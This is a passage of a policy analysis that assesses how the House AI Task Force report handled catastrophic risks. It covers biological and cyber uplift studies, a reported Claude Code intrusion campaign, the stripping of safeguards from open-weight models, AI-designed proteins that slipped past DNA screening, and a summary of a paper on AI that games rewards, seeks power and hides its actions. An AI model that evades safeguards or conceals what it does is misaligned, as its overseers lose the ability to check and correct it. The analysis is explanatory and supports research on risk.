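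The investigation ended on 20 November 2026 with a report by Andrew Garbarino of New York and John Moolenaar of Michigan, the Republican chairmen of the two committees. Neither had served on the Task Force. The House Select Committee on China announced the report in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The chairmen had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and had received classified briefings. They compared Chinese AI to Huawei and ZTE's telecommunications equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI will be harder to remove, since companies can modify a model, rename it and build it into other products.

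Much of this concerns dependence on a rival country rather than catastrophe, but some of the evidence bears directly on the Task Force's finding. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's report from September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under American export controls, could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. The developer judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen added that anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

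An American company has a commercial interest in warnings about a Chinese competitor. NIST found, more narrowly, that Zhipu's model was better at cyber tasks than any earlier open-weight model. The chairmen said it was no longer safe to assume that Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity, although a five-month gap is not much shorter. Mahmood, a witness before the Select Committee in April 2026, had put the general gap at about seven months. The more important change is in what a model five months behind can do. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues were confident about software flaws because they assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. If the developer's comparison is right, that assumption needs checking again.

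In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the chairmen cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins were a demonstrable harm in the Task Force's sense, though hardly a physical threat and far short of a catastrophe. A marginal-risk analysis would need to establish how much of this the attacker could have done with older tools, which cannot be determined from press reports alone.

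The chairmen made twelve recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones, which include an American open-weight initiative, records of which models a product contains, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The evaluations would partly fulfil the Task Force's advice to monitor. The ban could protect an agency from a model with hidden flaws, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model.

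Some researchers would tie the precautions to what a model can do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring for any open model that surpasses the best closed ones. It would also set triggers for new evaluations, because a comparison at the time of release cannot show what people will later do with the weights. But reserving the strictest treatment for models ahead of the closed frontier would miss the kind of case the chairmen describe, where a model some months behind is already capable enough to be dangerous.

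The American alternative has the same problem, because attackers could also remove the safeguards from a model as good at hacking as Zhipu's if an American company published one. The Task Force had accepted that a future open system might be powerful enough to need a different approach, but it did not say how powerful. The recommendations Smalley lists do not set a limit for American models either.

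## What the report says about weapons and cyberattacks

The Task Force came closest to discussing catastrophe in a short passage on page 157, in the chapter on open models. There it considered how someone might use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. It wrote that advanced cyberattacks "remain largely speculative" and thought CBRN attacks would be harder to carry out because an attacker needs physical materials. On page 161 it advised Congress to evaluate CBRN threats and to restrict the physical tools for such attacks instead of information.

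This reasoning fits nuclear weapons well. The basic physics of an atomic bomb has been public for decades, and the main obstacle for a terrorist group is getting enriched uranium or plutonium. Biological weapons are harder to police because ordinary laboratories use much of the same equipment. A cyberattack needs no special materials. If physical barriers keep attacks rare, Congress should have expected AI-run cyberattacks first, but the members called those attacks speculative.

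A physical barrier also does not cancel the effect of better information. In the simplest model,

chance of a successful attack = chance of a workable plan × chance of carrying it out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 10 percent chance of producing a workable plan and a 1 percent chance of carrying it out. Its overall chance of success is 0.1 percent. If a chatbot raises the chance of a workable plan to 20 percent, the overall chance doubles to 0.2 percent. Equipment controls that halved the chance of carrying out the plan would bring it back to 0.1 percent. The difficulty of the laboratory work keeps the overall chance small, but however hard that work is, doubling the chance of a workable plan doubles the overall chance of success.

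The model also assumes that a chatbot helps only with the plan. Many experts think that what amateurs lack is the *tacit knowledge* biologists gain in the lab, such as a feel for why an experiment has failed. If a chatbot can supply some of it, AI weakens the physical barrier too.

### The studies behind the passage

The evidence on chemical weapons came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to search for medicines. To prepare for an invited talk on misuse at an arms control conference in Switzerland, its scientists changed software that normally penalised toxic molecules so that it rewarded toxicity. Within hours the software had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

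Nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug design, treats the exercise as proof that people can redirect such software very easily, but not that any particular new molecule is toxic. That supports the members' point that a design is not a weapon. But the scientists who ran the exercise also warned that many companies will synthesise chemicals for customers and that few checks stop them from making a new poison. Their paper therefore supports controlling the physical tools more than it supports relying on the difficulty of making a weapon.

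The report's evidence on biology came from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In October 2023, RAND published preliminary findings from conversations with language models about biological attacks. The models gave no explicit instructions for making a weapon, but some of their answers might have helped with planning an attack. The researchers did not yet know whether an internet search would have helped just as much.

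*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported an experiment on that question. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four invented scenarios, one involving a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend at most 80 hours on it. Four teams had only the internet, while eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biology and logistics scores, so a plan with good logistics but hopeless biology would score low.

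The teams with a language model averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest satisfactory score. The researchers concluded that the models could not usefully help plan a biological attack.

Twelve teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The published scores give a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, which is reassuring about that product but less so about an open model with its safeguards removed. The experiment covered only planning and involved no laboratory work.

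The study also did not establish how much a model helps novices. Two extra teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models had access to a model, and their plans ranked last and third from last of the 15. No similar team worked without a model, so the researchers could not tell whether it had helped. Another extra team, skilled at getting round safeguards but with no background in biology, wrote the highest-scoring plan. However, fewer experts judged that plan, and they skipped the final round of discussion, which had lowered the other scores. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's result to careful reading of scientific papers rather than to the model. Evidently, capable outsiders in 2023 could make some progress using information they did not need AI to find.

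The history of terrorism supports the members' argument better. The RAND researchers counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about one in 5,800. The median number of deaths was zero. Still, RAND had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker, and it advised the government to keep watching. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought policymakers should treat RAND's experiment and a similar one as guides to better research, not as conclusive evidence.

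The Task Force could also draw on a Department of Homeland Security assessment of AI and CBRN threats. The department sent it to President Biden in April 2024 and released its findings in June. Axios' *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity* (2024) reported that the department thought AI's influence on research could be good or bad, depending on the user's intent and the quality of the data. FedScoop reported that the department also suggested identity checks on customers of high-risk tools and services, and a standard framework for testing AI models before release.

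Late in 2024, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues) described tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory of how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, could help people with standard laboratory tasks. These tests were closer to what the members needed to know than RAND's, which had tested planning with models from 2023. But the Los Alamos tests had only just begun, and the members could reasonably have said that there were no results yet.

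### How well the physical barrier has held

Later tests have weakened the claim that AI adds little to what an attacker can find online. In April 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22 percent of the questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 percent. The questions were meant to test know-how that people usually learn through lab work, so a high score is more worrying than one on a textbook exam.

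In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, partly because of an experiment similar to RAND's. People using the model with its safeguards off scored about two and a half times as high on written plans for obtaining a biological weapon as people using only the internet. The groups were small and, as in RAND's experiment, nobody did any laboratory work. But two years earlier, RAND had found no benefit from a model in a similar exercise.

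Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that the danger had arrived before the Task Force published its report. They questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and judged the guidance accurate. One was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released five months before the report. They also dispute the importance of tacit knowledge, citing a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the complicated chemistry needed to make a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can succeed, but not how often this happens. Brent and McKelvey also knew enough to recognise correct answers, so their test doesn't show whether a novice would notice a wrong one.

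A laboratory trial gave the members' argument more support. In February 2026 the research group Active Site and its collaborators reported a randomised trial in which 153 people with little experience spent eight weeks on tasks similar to some of those involved in making a virus. About 5 percent of the people with access to language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with the models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. So few people in either group completed the sequence that the trial could not rule out a modest benefit from the models.

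The models of mid-2025, then, gave good answers but did not turn many beginners into competent virologists. This result will become outdated, as RAND's did, because the models of late 2026 are much stronger. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 paper, covers another kind of AI besides chatbots, models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences. Researchers can increasingly use these models to predict results that once took long series of experiments, which reduces the amount of physical work. Skilled scientists would gain most from them, so they matter more for what an expert group or a government could do than for what a lone amateur could.

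### Cyberattacks since the report

In December 2024, it was fair to call advanced cyberattacks by AI "largely speculative". Criminals were using chatbots to write more convincing emails, but nobody had publicly documented a sophisticated attack run mostly by AI. The underlying ability was less speculative, since Google had announced a month earlier that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable, previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

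The description was out of date within eleven months. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The operation was advanced, even though the group broke into only a small number of its targets and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

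Anthropic could investigate and ban the attackers' accounts only because the attackers used a closed model. The task force gave its judgment about cyberattacks in a chapter on open models, and a mistake about those models was likely to be the hardest to notice.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It initially gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Axios reported that members of the House Homeland Security Committee attended a briefing that month on models whose safeguards people had bypassed. By September an open-weight Chinese model had almost caught up, according to a comparison by the developer that the committee's chairman later cited.

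Congress has also begun to hear the two dangers described together. Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* records a speaker's warning that models able to hunt for software flaws could also help someone through the hardest steps of building a biological weapon. The speaker mainly feared that a foreign adversary would copy an American model, remove its safeguards and release it. Such a release would make the division on page 157 less useful, since one download would give an attacker both abilities.

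Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) blamed part of the cyber risk on companies underinvesting in security because they often do not pay for the damage when it fails. The experts also said that government lacked people who could translate between the AI laboratories and the public bodies that respond to crises.

The members' judgment about CBRN weapons has held up better than their judgment about cyberattacks. There is no public evidence that anyone has built a CBRN weapon with decisive help from AI, whereas AI-run hacking is now well documented. One reason is that the members based their view of CBRN weapons on the need for physical materials, which better models did not remove. When they called advanced cyberattacks "speculative", they were describing only the evidence at the time. Someone who takes "advanced" to mean an attack that disables a country's power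 grid could still call such attacks speculative, because the documented ones have fallen far short of catastrophe.

### DNA synthesis screening

If Congress was to restrict physical tools, made-to-order DNA was an obvious place to start. Biologists send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. *Screening* means checking the sequence for dangerous material and confirming that the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. Tim Fist, who works at the Institute for Progress, had spoken to the Task Force. The institute's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls synthetic DNA the best single point at which to interrupt work on an engineered pandemic, because almost every route depends on it. The materials for one virus's genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than $1,000 now.

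The members cited a second RAND study, *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (2024), which reviewed government guidelines, industry rules, state proposals and scientific papers. It recommended a common procedure for checking orders and customers, a database of orders to help companies spot suspicious patterns that no single company would see, a way to alert law enforcement, and a system for verifying that companies followed the rules. The study supports the members' belief that physical controls are practical, and also gives some idea of how little was in place. In April, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2024), which advises Congress, noted that there were two differing sets of screening guidance, both voluntary.

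Some companies skip voluntary screening to save money, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), and can then undercut those that pay for it. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had led to a partial remedy, a rule that would have required federally funded scientists to buy from companies that screened. The center estimated that the government funds about 75 percent of American research in the life sciences, so the rule would have covered most of the market without a new law. But it would not have applied to buyers without federal funding, which a terrorist is unlikely to have.

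The White House had given customers until April 2025 to comply with the rule, but in May President Trump issued an order that cancelled the requirement and told officials to replace it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the future of screening after that order as uncertain. The executive branch has since produced a new policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative considers it workable in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, but the policy, like the earlier rule, covers only federally funded science, and the initiative wants Congress to extend screening to everyone else.

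Congress has had several bills that would help:

- Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican who had served on the Task Force, joined Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, in April 2025 to introduce U.S. Congress' *H. R. 3029* (2025), which supports work on screening. The House sent it to the Science Committee.
- The Securing Gene Synthesis Act would make screening mandatory. Anna Eshoo introduced a version in 2023, a year before she argued that controls on physical tools were better than California's SB 1047.
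- The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would apply to every company selling synthetic DNA to American customers. According to an opinion article, Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, inspectors would audit the companies and test them with simulated attacks.

By the summer of 2026, it was hard to find a prominent opponent of mandatory DNA synthesis screening. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, which called on Congress to act that session. The letter describes the agreement as rare among groups "that are often at odds". Signing was easy for the AI executives because the burden would fall on DNA companies, but many of the largest DNA companies already screen and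 would benefit if their competitors had to do the same.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, industry support and recent biosecurity incidents, and lists gridlock in Congress among the main obstacles. Hopkins suggests that the government could meanwhile require screening through its own purchasing rules. A law covering the whole American market might also spread screening abroad, because foreign companies would have to screen to sell there. As of November 2026, Congress had not passed such a law. Screening, the most promising physical restriction, therefore still did not apply to private customers spending private money, two years after the Task Force advised restricting physical tools instead of information.

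Screening does not address chemical weapons or pathogens collected from nature, and AI can make screening harder. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-altered designs of dangerous proteins had slipped past several companies' screening software. The companies improved the software, which then caught most but not all of the designs. Physical controls will therefore need regular updates as AI improves, and a statute that fixed one list of forbidden sequences would soon be out of date.

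### The national security chapter

The chapter on national security (pages 39 to 53) is mostly about how the armed forces should use AI and how the United States can stay ahead of China. The members made a single remark there about risks from AI "with advanced capabilities", but did not discuss what such a system might do or how the Pentagon should prepare for one.

The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Task Force wanted "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval, and asked the House Armed Services Committee to lead that oversight by holding hearings. Such oversight could catch an unreliable weapon before it killed the wrong people. It would cover a privately developed frontier model only if the armed forces bought it.

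The members also supported human control over the launch of nuclear weapons. Lieu had proposed a bill on this in April 2023 with Don Beyer, Ken Buck and Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts. It would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. The Pentagon already had a policy of keeping a person involved in every launch decision, but a statute would have been harder to undo. The bill did not pass on its own.

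Congress adopted a milder version of Lieu's bill in the annual defence law that Biden signed on 23 December 2024, six days after the Task Force published its report. The law made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike a ban on spending, a statement of policy does not cut off money for a system that violates it. But the law also covers how officials confirm that an order is genuine, which Lieu's bill does not.

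That addition matters because a person who makes the final decision can still depend on machines for the facts. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. An officer who had learned to trust an AI system's warnings might have believed the alarm, and a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented that mistake.

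An AI system launching a nuclear weapon was a speculative harm by any reading of the Task Force's terms, since none had ever done so. The members still supported a safeguard, which required almost no change from the armed forces, who were already following it, or from companies, none of which had a product that depended on the opposite policy.

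## What the report says about advanced AI and its future

The chapters on open models and national security discuss what people might do with the AI of 2024 or its near successors. The report says much less about what the members expected of AI in 2030, or whether they thought people would keep control of it. It contains no forecast of what AI will be able to do, no range of dates for AGI, and no scenario in which AI becomes far more capable.

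The glossary (pages 249 to 250) has no entry for AGI or frontier AI, and the members wrote in an appendix that frontier AI is hard to define. They were right, since neither the computing power nor the money spent on training a model directly shows what it can do. But a glossary entry can describe a contested term without settling its meaning. The members' list of 15 areas for future study (page 248) also omits AGI and loss of control, though they could have included both without taking a position on either.

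The research chapter comes closest to discussing catastrophic risk. One sentence on page 64 mentions "theoretical safety concerns", near a footnote that cites *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement on extinction that Lieu signed.

### The paper in the footnote

Hendrycks and his co-authors sort catastrophic risks by cause. Some come from people who intend harm, such as a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen or a government that uses it to make its rule permanent. In 2023 somebody connected GPT-4 to a program called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It failed, but Hendrycks and his co-authors take it as proof that a few people will try such things with stronger models.

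Competition is another cause. A company that stops to fix a dangerous product may lose its market to one that doesn't, and an army that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to a faster one. The authors' example from industry is the Ford Pinto, which Ford rushed into production in the 1970s with a fuel tank prone to catching fire in collisions.

They also expect accidents, even in careful organisations. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. OpenAI had a harmless accident when a coding error reversed the goal of a training run, which then trained the model overnight to produce the most offensive text possible.

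The last cause is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI player for points in a boat-racing game. It learned to go round in circles hitting the same targets, which scored more than finishing the race. The authors argue that a more capable system would exploit flaws in its instructions more effectively, and might seek money, computing power or influence because these help with almost any goal. It might also hide its actions if it expected people to interfere.

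The paper gives no probabilities. Its historical cases show that rushed products, laboratory leaks and badly specified goals all happen, but not that they will lead to a catastrophe. In 2023, the paper had to rely mostly on argument to connect a boat going in circles to a system that takes over a power grid. "Theoretical" fairly describes that part of the paper, but not the parts about competition and accidents, which rest on a century of industrial experience.

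The paper's proposals include legal liability for developers, independent audits, restricted access to the most dangerous models, and a requirement that developers show a system is safe before they deploy it. The report cites the paper but does not describe its argument or proposals.

### How well anyone can test a model

The task force judged that current methods of evaluating AI lack rigour (pages 64 to 66). Its recommendations support research on better methods and voluntary standards (pages 71 to 77).

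Good evidence supported the judgment. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that changing only the formatting of test questions, such as the spacing and punctuation, could shift one model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public test. Several models did noticeably worse on the new problems, probably because the old ones were in their training data, though the strongest models showed little decline.

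Rare failures are harder still. Suppose that testers ask a model for help with a weapon in *n* different ways and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that testers cannot rule out with 95 percent confidence is the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A model that refuses all 1,000 test requests could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent. If users later made a million such requests, it might comply with 3,000 of them. This estimate assumes that the testers' requests resemble attackers' requests, which is doubtful because attackers look for requests that nobody tested.

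Research on testing is probably the report's most useful contribution on catastrophic risk, and members could support it whatever they thought of the danger. The Computing Research Association, which represents university computer science departments among others, thought the members were sending "the right signals" about research (Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report*, 2024). But a voluntary standard does not require a developer to run a test or act on a bad result. The science of testing also still lagged behind AI in September 2026, when Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* described frontier AI as exposing the limits of today's testing systems.

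### The AI Safety Institute and the bill to make it permanent

The AI Safety Institute was the federal body that did this work. The Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST in the winter of 2023–24. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test new models before release. The day after the Task Force published its report, the institute and its British counterpart published a joint test of OpenAI's model o1. No statute had created the institute, so a new president could close it.

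Obernolte and Lieu had already tried to fix that. On 9 September 2024, they introduced H.R. 9497, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, with Zoe Lofgren and Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the House Science Committee. The bill would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability at NIST. According to DLA Piper (2024), this would in effect have written the existing institute into law under another name.

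The bill would have required the center to support research on risks "across several timescales, including demonstrable safety risks". The word "including" means the center could have studied other risks too. It would also have had to assess scenarios in which people could deploy AI in ways that endangered the economy or national security. The Task Force's two leaders had therefore proposed that a federal agency write scenarios for advanced AI three months before they published a report that contained none. However, the bill's wording is about how people deploy AI and only loosely covers a system that escapes control.

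The center could not have compelled a company to share data, and the bill gave no agency new power to regulate. The bill authorised $10 million for the 2025 fiscal year, and the section would have expired after six years. It also barred federal, state and local agencies from regulating a company using information the company had given NIST for this work. Under such a rule, a developer has less to fear from a government test and so more reason to hand over an unreleased model. But if the center had found that a model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, no regulator could have used the information the company provided to regulate it.

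The House Science Committee's page *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and Scale AI among the bill's supporters, along with the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted much stricter law. The committee approved the bill on 11 September. It was one of nine AI bills that passed that day, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript of the session, and DLA Piper called it the only one to meet any dissent. The full House never voted on it, and AGORA's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct.

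The institute continued under the new president, with a new name and a different emphasis. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained that people had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", CIO Dive reported. CAISI stayed inside NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI (NIST, 2025).

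Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing from Harvard, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the institute's core mission had continued under a new name (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

CAISI's later work mostly supports the second view. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). That month Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models, and it had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).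 In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risk a model poses in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI [sic] partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of Scale's partnership with CAISI.

Carvao's worry about accountability is better supported. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so the public could not judge whether developers who followed it would be doing enough. The 2026 bills that would give CAISI a basis in law had not passed, so its work still depended on the administration's support and the companies' consent.

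### What the members forecast instead

The members were willing to forecast electricity use, reporting in the energy chapter that data centres might use between 4.6 and 9.1 percent of American electricity by 2030. The range comes from the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that does research for the power industry. In May 2024, the institute applied four growth rates to an estimate of data centres' 2023 use, which was about 152 terawatt-hours, or roughly 4 percent of the national total.

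| Yearly growth in data centres' electricity use | Use in 2030 (terawatt-hours) | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 196 | 4.6% |
| 5% | 214 | 5.0% |
| 10% | 296 | 6.8% |
| 15% | 404 | 9.1% |

In the table's top row, 152 grows by 3.7% a year for seven years to reach about 196 (152 × 1.037⁷). The institute did not claim to know which growth rate was right, and its highest figure is about twice its lowest. Legislators can still use the table, because a utility that could meet the demand in the first row might need new power stations to meet the demand in the last.

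The report's range for data centres' share of US electricity was also soon out of date. On 20 December 2024, three days after the Task Force's press conference, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that the share would be between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. Nobody concluded that the members should have left electricity out, since a forecast with a source and a date can be corrected.

The same chapter (pages 163 to 167) describes *scaling laws*, the regular way in which AI models improve as developers train them with more computing power and data. Jared Kaplan, who later spoke at the Senate's doomsday forum, published the best-known early version with colleagues in 2020. They measured a model's *loss*, which is roughly how badly it predicts the next word of a text. When model size and data grew in the right proportions, they found that

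loss ∝ (computing power)^−0.05.

Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, reducing it by about 11 percent. Companies can predict that improvement before they spend the money, which helps explain why they build such large data centres.

In August 2024 the research group Epoch AI looked at the likely supply of power, chips and data and concluded that by 2030 a developer could probably train a model with about 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. By Kaplan's formula, that increase would cut the loss by about 37 percent.

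No formula known in 2024 could convert a 37 percent reduction in a model's loss into the chance that it could run a company or design a virus. This is the best technical defence of the members' decision to forecast electricity demand but not AI capabilities. But the electricity forecast implied a forecast about AI, because data centres would grow by 15 percent a year only if companies expected better AI to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The members did not discuss what such AI might be able to do.

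In March 2025, three months after the report, the evaluation group METR published a usable measure of AI ability. It timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then found the length of task that each AI model completed half the time. For the best model then available, that was a task that took people about 50 minutes, and the length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. This work came too late for the task force's members to cite, but they could have asked for something like it, with slow and fast scenarios like those the power industry had supplied for electricity.

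### How the Senate dealt with AGI

The Senate AI Working Group's roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, did address AGI. Democrats Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young published it in May 2024, seven months before the House report. The roadmap's introduction lists "potential doomsday scenarios" among the reasons the four senators began working together.

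In their passage on AGI, on page 19, the senators acknowledged great uncertainty about whether general-purpose AI will get that far, and no agreement on what would count. They therefore asked the relevant committees to define AGI with experts' help, to characterise both its likelihood and the size of the risks, which a break-even calculation needs, and to base a policy framework on the result.

The Senate AI Working Group also wanted the intelligence agencies to keep monitoring rivals' progress towards AGI. It asked committees to decide when testing before release should be compulsory, and to look for substitute measurements where tests were inadequate. It also called for a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does nuclear weapons data. The senators recommended basing rules on what AI systems can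 do and taking account of short-, medium- and long-term risks.

The roadmap's provisions on AGI were not very demanding. It names no committee for the work, sets no deadline, and gives no probability or date of its own. The AGI item is one bullet in a list on national security. Max Tegmark praised the roadmap but said that the United States was far behind Europe and that more action was "urgently needed" (Tegmark). Still, a senator who wanted a hearing on AGI could point to a bipartisan document recommending the analysis, while a member of the House had nothing comparable.

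### Possible reasons for the omission

The report has no forecast for AI, and no member of the Task Force is known to have explained publicly why. Some evidence supports each of the likely explanations, and comparing the report with the Senate roadmap helps test them all.

The disagreement among experts is well documented. The Task Force's own speakers ranged from Tegmark to Marc Andreessen. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) traced most doomsday scenarios to the idea of a "God-like AI", a phrase popularised by the investor Ian Hogarth. Omaar works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. Such disagreement is a good reason not to publish a single date for AGI, but it does not explain why the Task Force's members left out the disagreement itself, which the senators described in two sentences.

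The need for agreement probably mattered too. DLA Piper called the report "consensus-driven", and all 24 members endorsed it. Agreement is harder among 24 members than among the four senators, and a single objection may have been enough to remove a paragraph. But there is no public evidence that anyone proposed a passage on AGI or objected to one. Even a sceptic might have accepted the senators' wording, which only asks committees to study the question.

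Committee jurisdiction may also help explain why the report leaves out AGI. The members consulted the standing committees, as the Office of Hakeem Jeffries noted, and many of the report's chapters cover fields that some House committee already handles, such as farming, health care or energy. No committee handles AGI, so no committee's staff had an obvious reason to ask for a chapter on it. The evidence shows how the task force worked, but not why it omitted AGI. The senators faced the same problem, writing that AI did not fall neatly under any single committee, but they still included AGI.

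Some members may have thought the danger remote. Obernolte had spent more than a year telling audiences that robot takeovers were the wrong thing to fear, and the word "theoretical" on page 64 is consistent with that. But Lieu had signed the extinction statement, and the bill he and Obernolte sponsored in September referred to several timescales. Thinking the risk remote might explain Obernolte's approach, but it can't explain why all 24 members signed the report.

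The most plausible explanation combines these. Obernolte drew the report's subjects from members' concerns, few members seem to have pressed for this one, and because the Task Force required unanimity, nobody had a reason to add a subject that might start an argument. This is an inference from how the Task Force worked, but the Senate roadmap makes it fairly clear that a bipartisan group in the same Congress could have mentioned AGI.

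### AI two years later

By December 2026, the best models could often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI had solved several famous open problems in mathematics and was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, which also used it for a growing share of their research. Experts still disagreed about whether this amounted to AGI and about when AI would overtake people at everything else.

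A crude forecast would have come close. Someone who took METR's figure of 50 minutes in early 2025 and assumed a doubling every seven months would have expected three doublings by late 2026, and so tasks of

50 × 2³ = 400 minutes,

or nearly seven hours. If anything, this was slightly too cautious. One successful extrapolation does not prove that the trend will last, and it covers software better than laboratory work or politics. But it was about as good as most forecasts of electricity use, and Congress could have planned around it.

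The omission did little harm to much of the report. The advice on farming or health care did not depend on when AGI would arrive, and the advice on testing became more valuable as models improved. According to the Computing Research Association, the members called the report "a tool for identifying and evaluating AI policy proposals". But it was of little use in 2026 for evaluating a proposal about AI agents that carry out AI research, or about a model that its developer might lose control of, because a committee could not learn from it whether the members had expected such systems in two years or in fifty. A committee also could not tell which parts of the report to revise first when AI advanced quickly.

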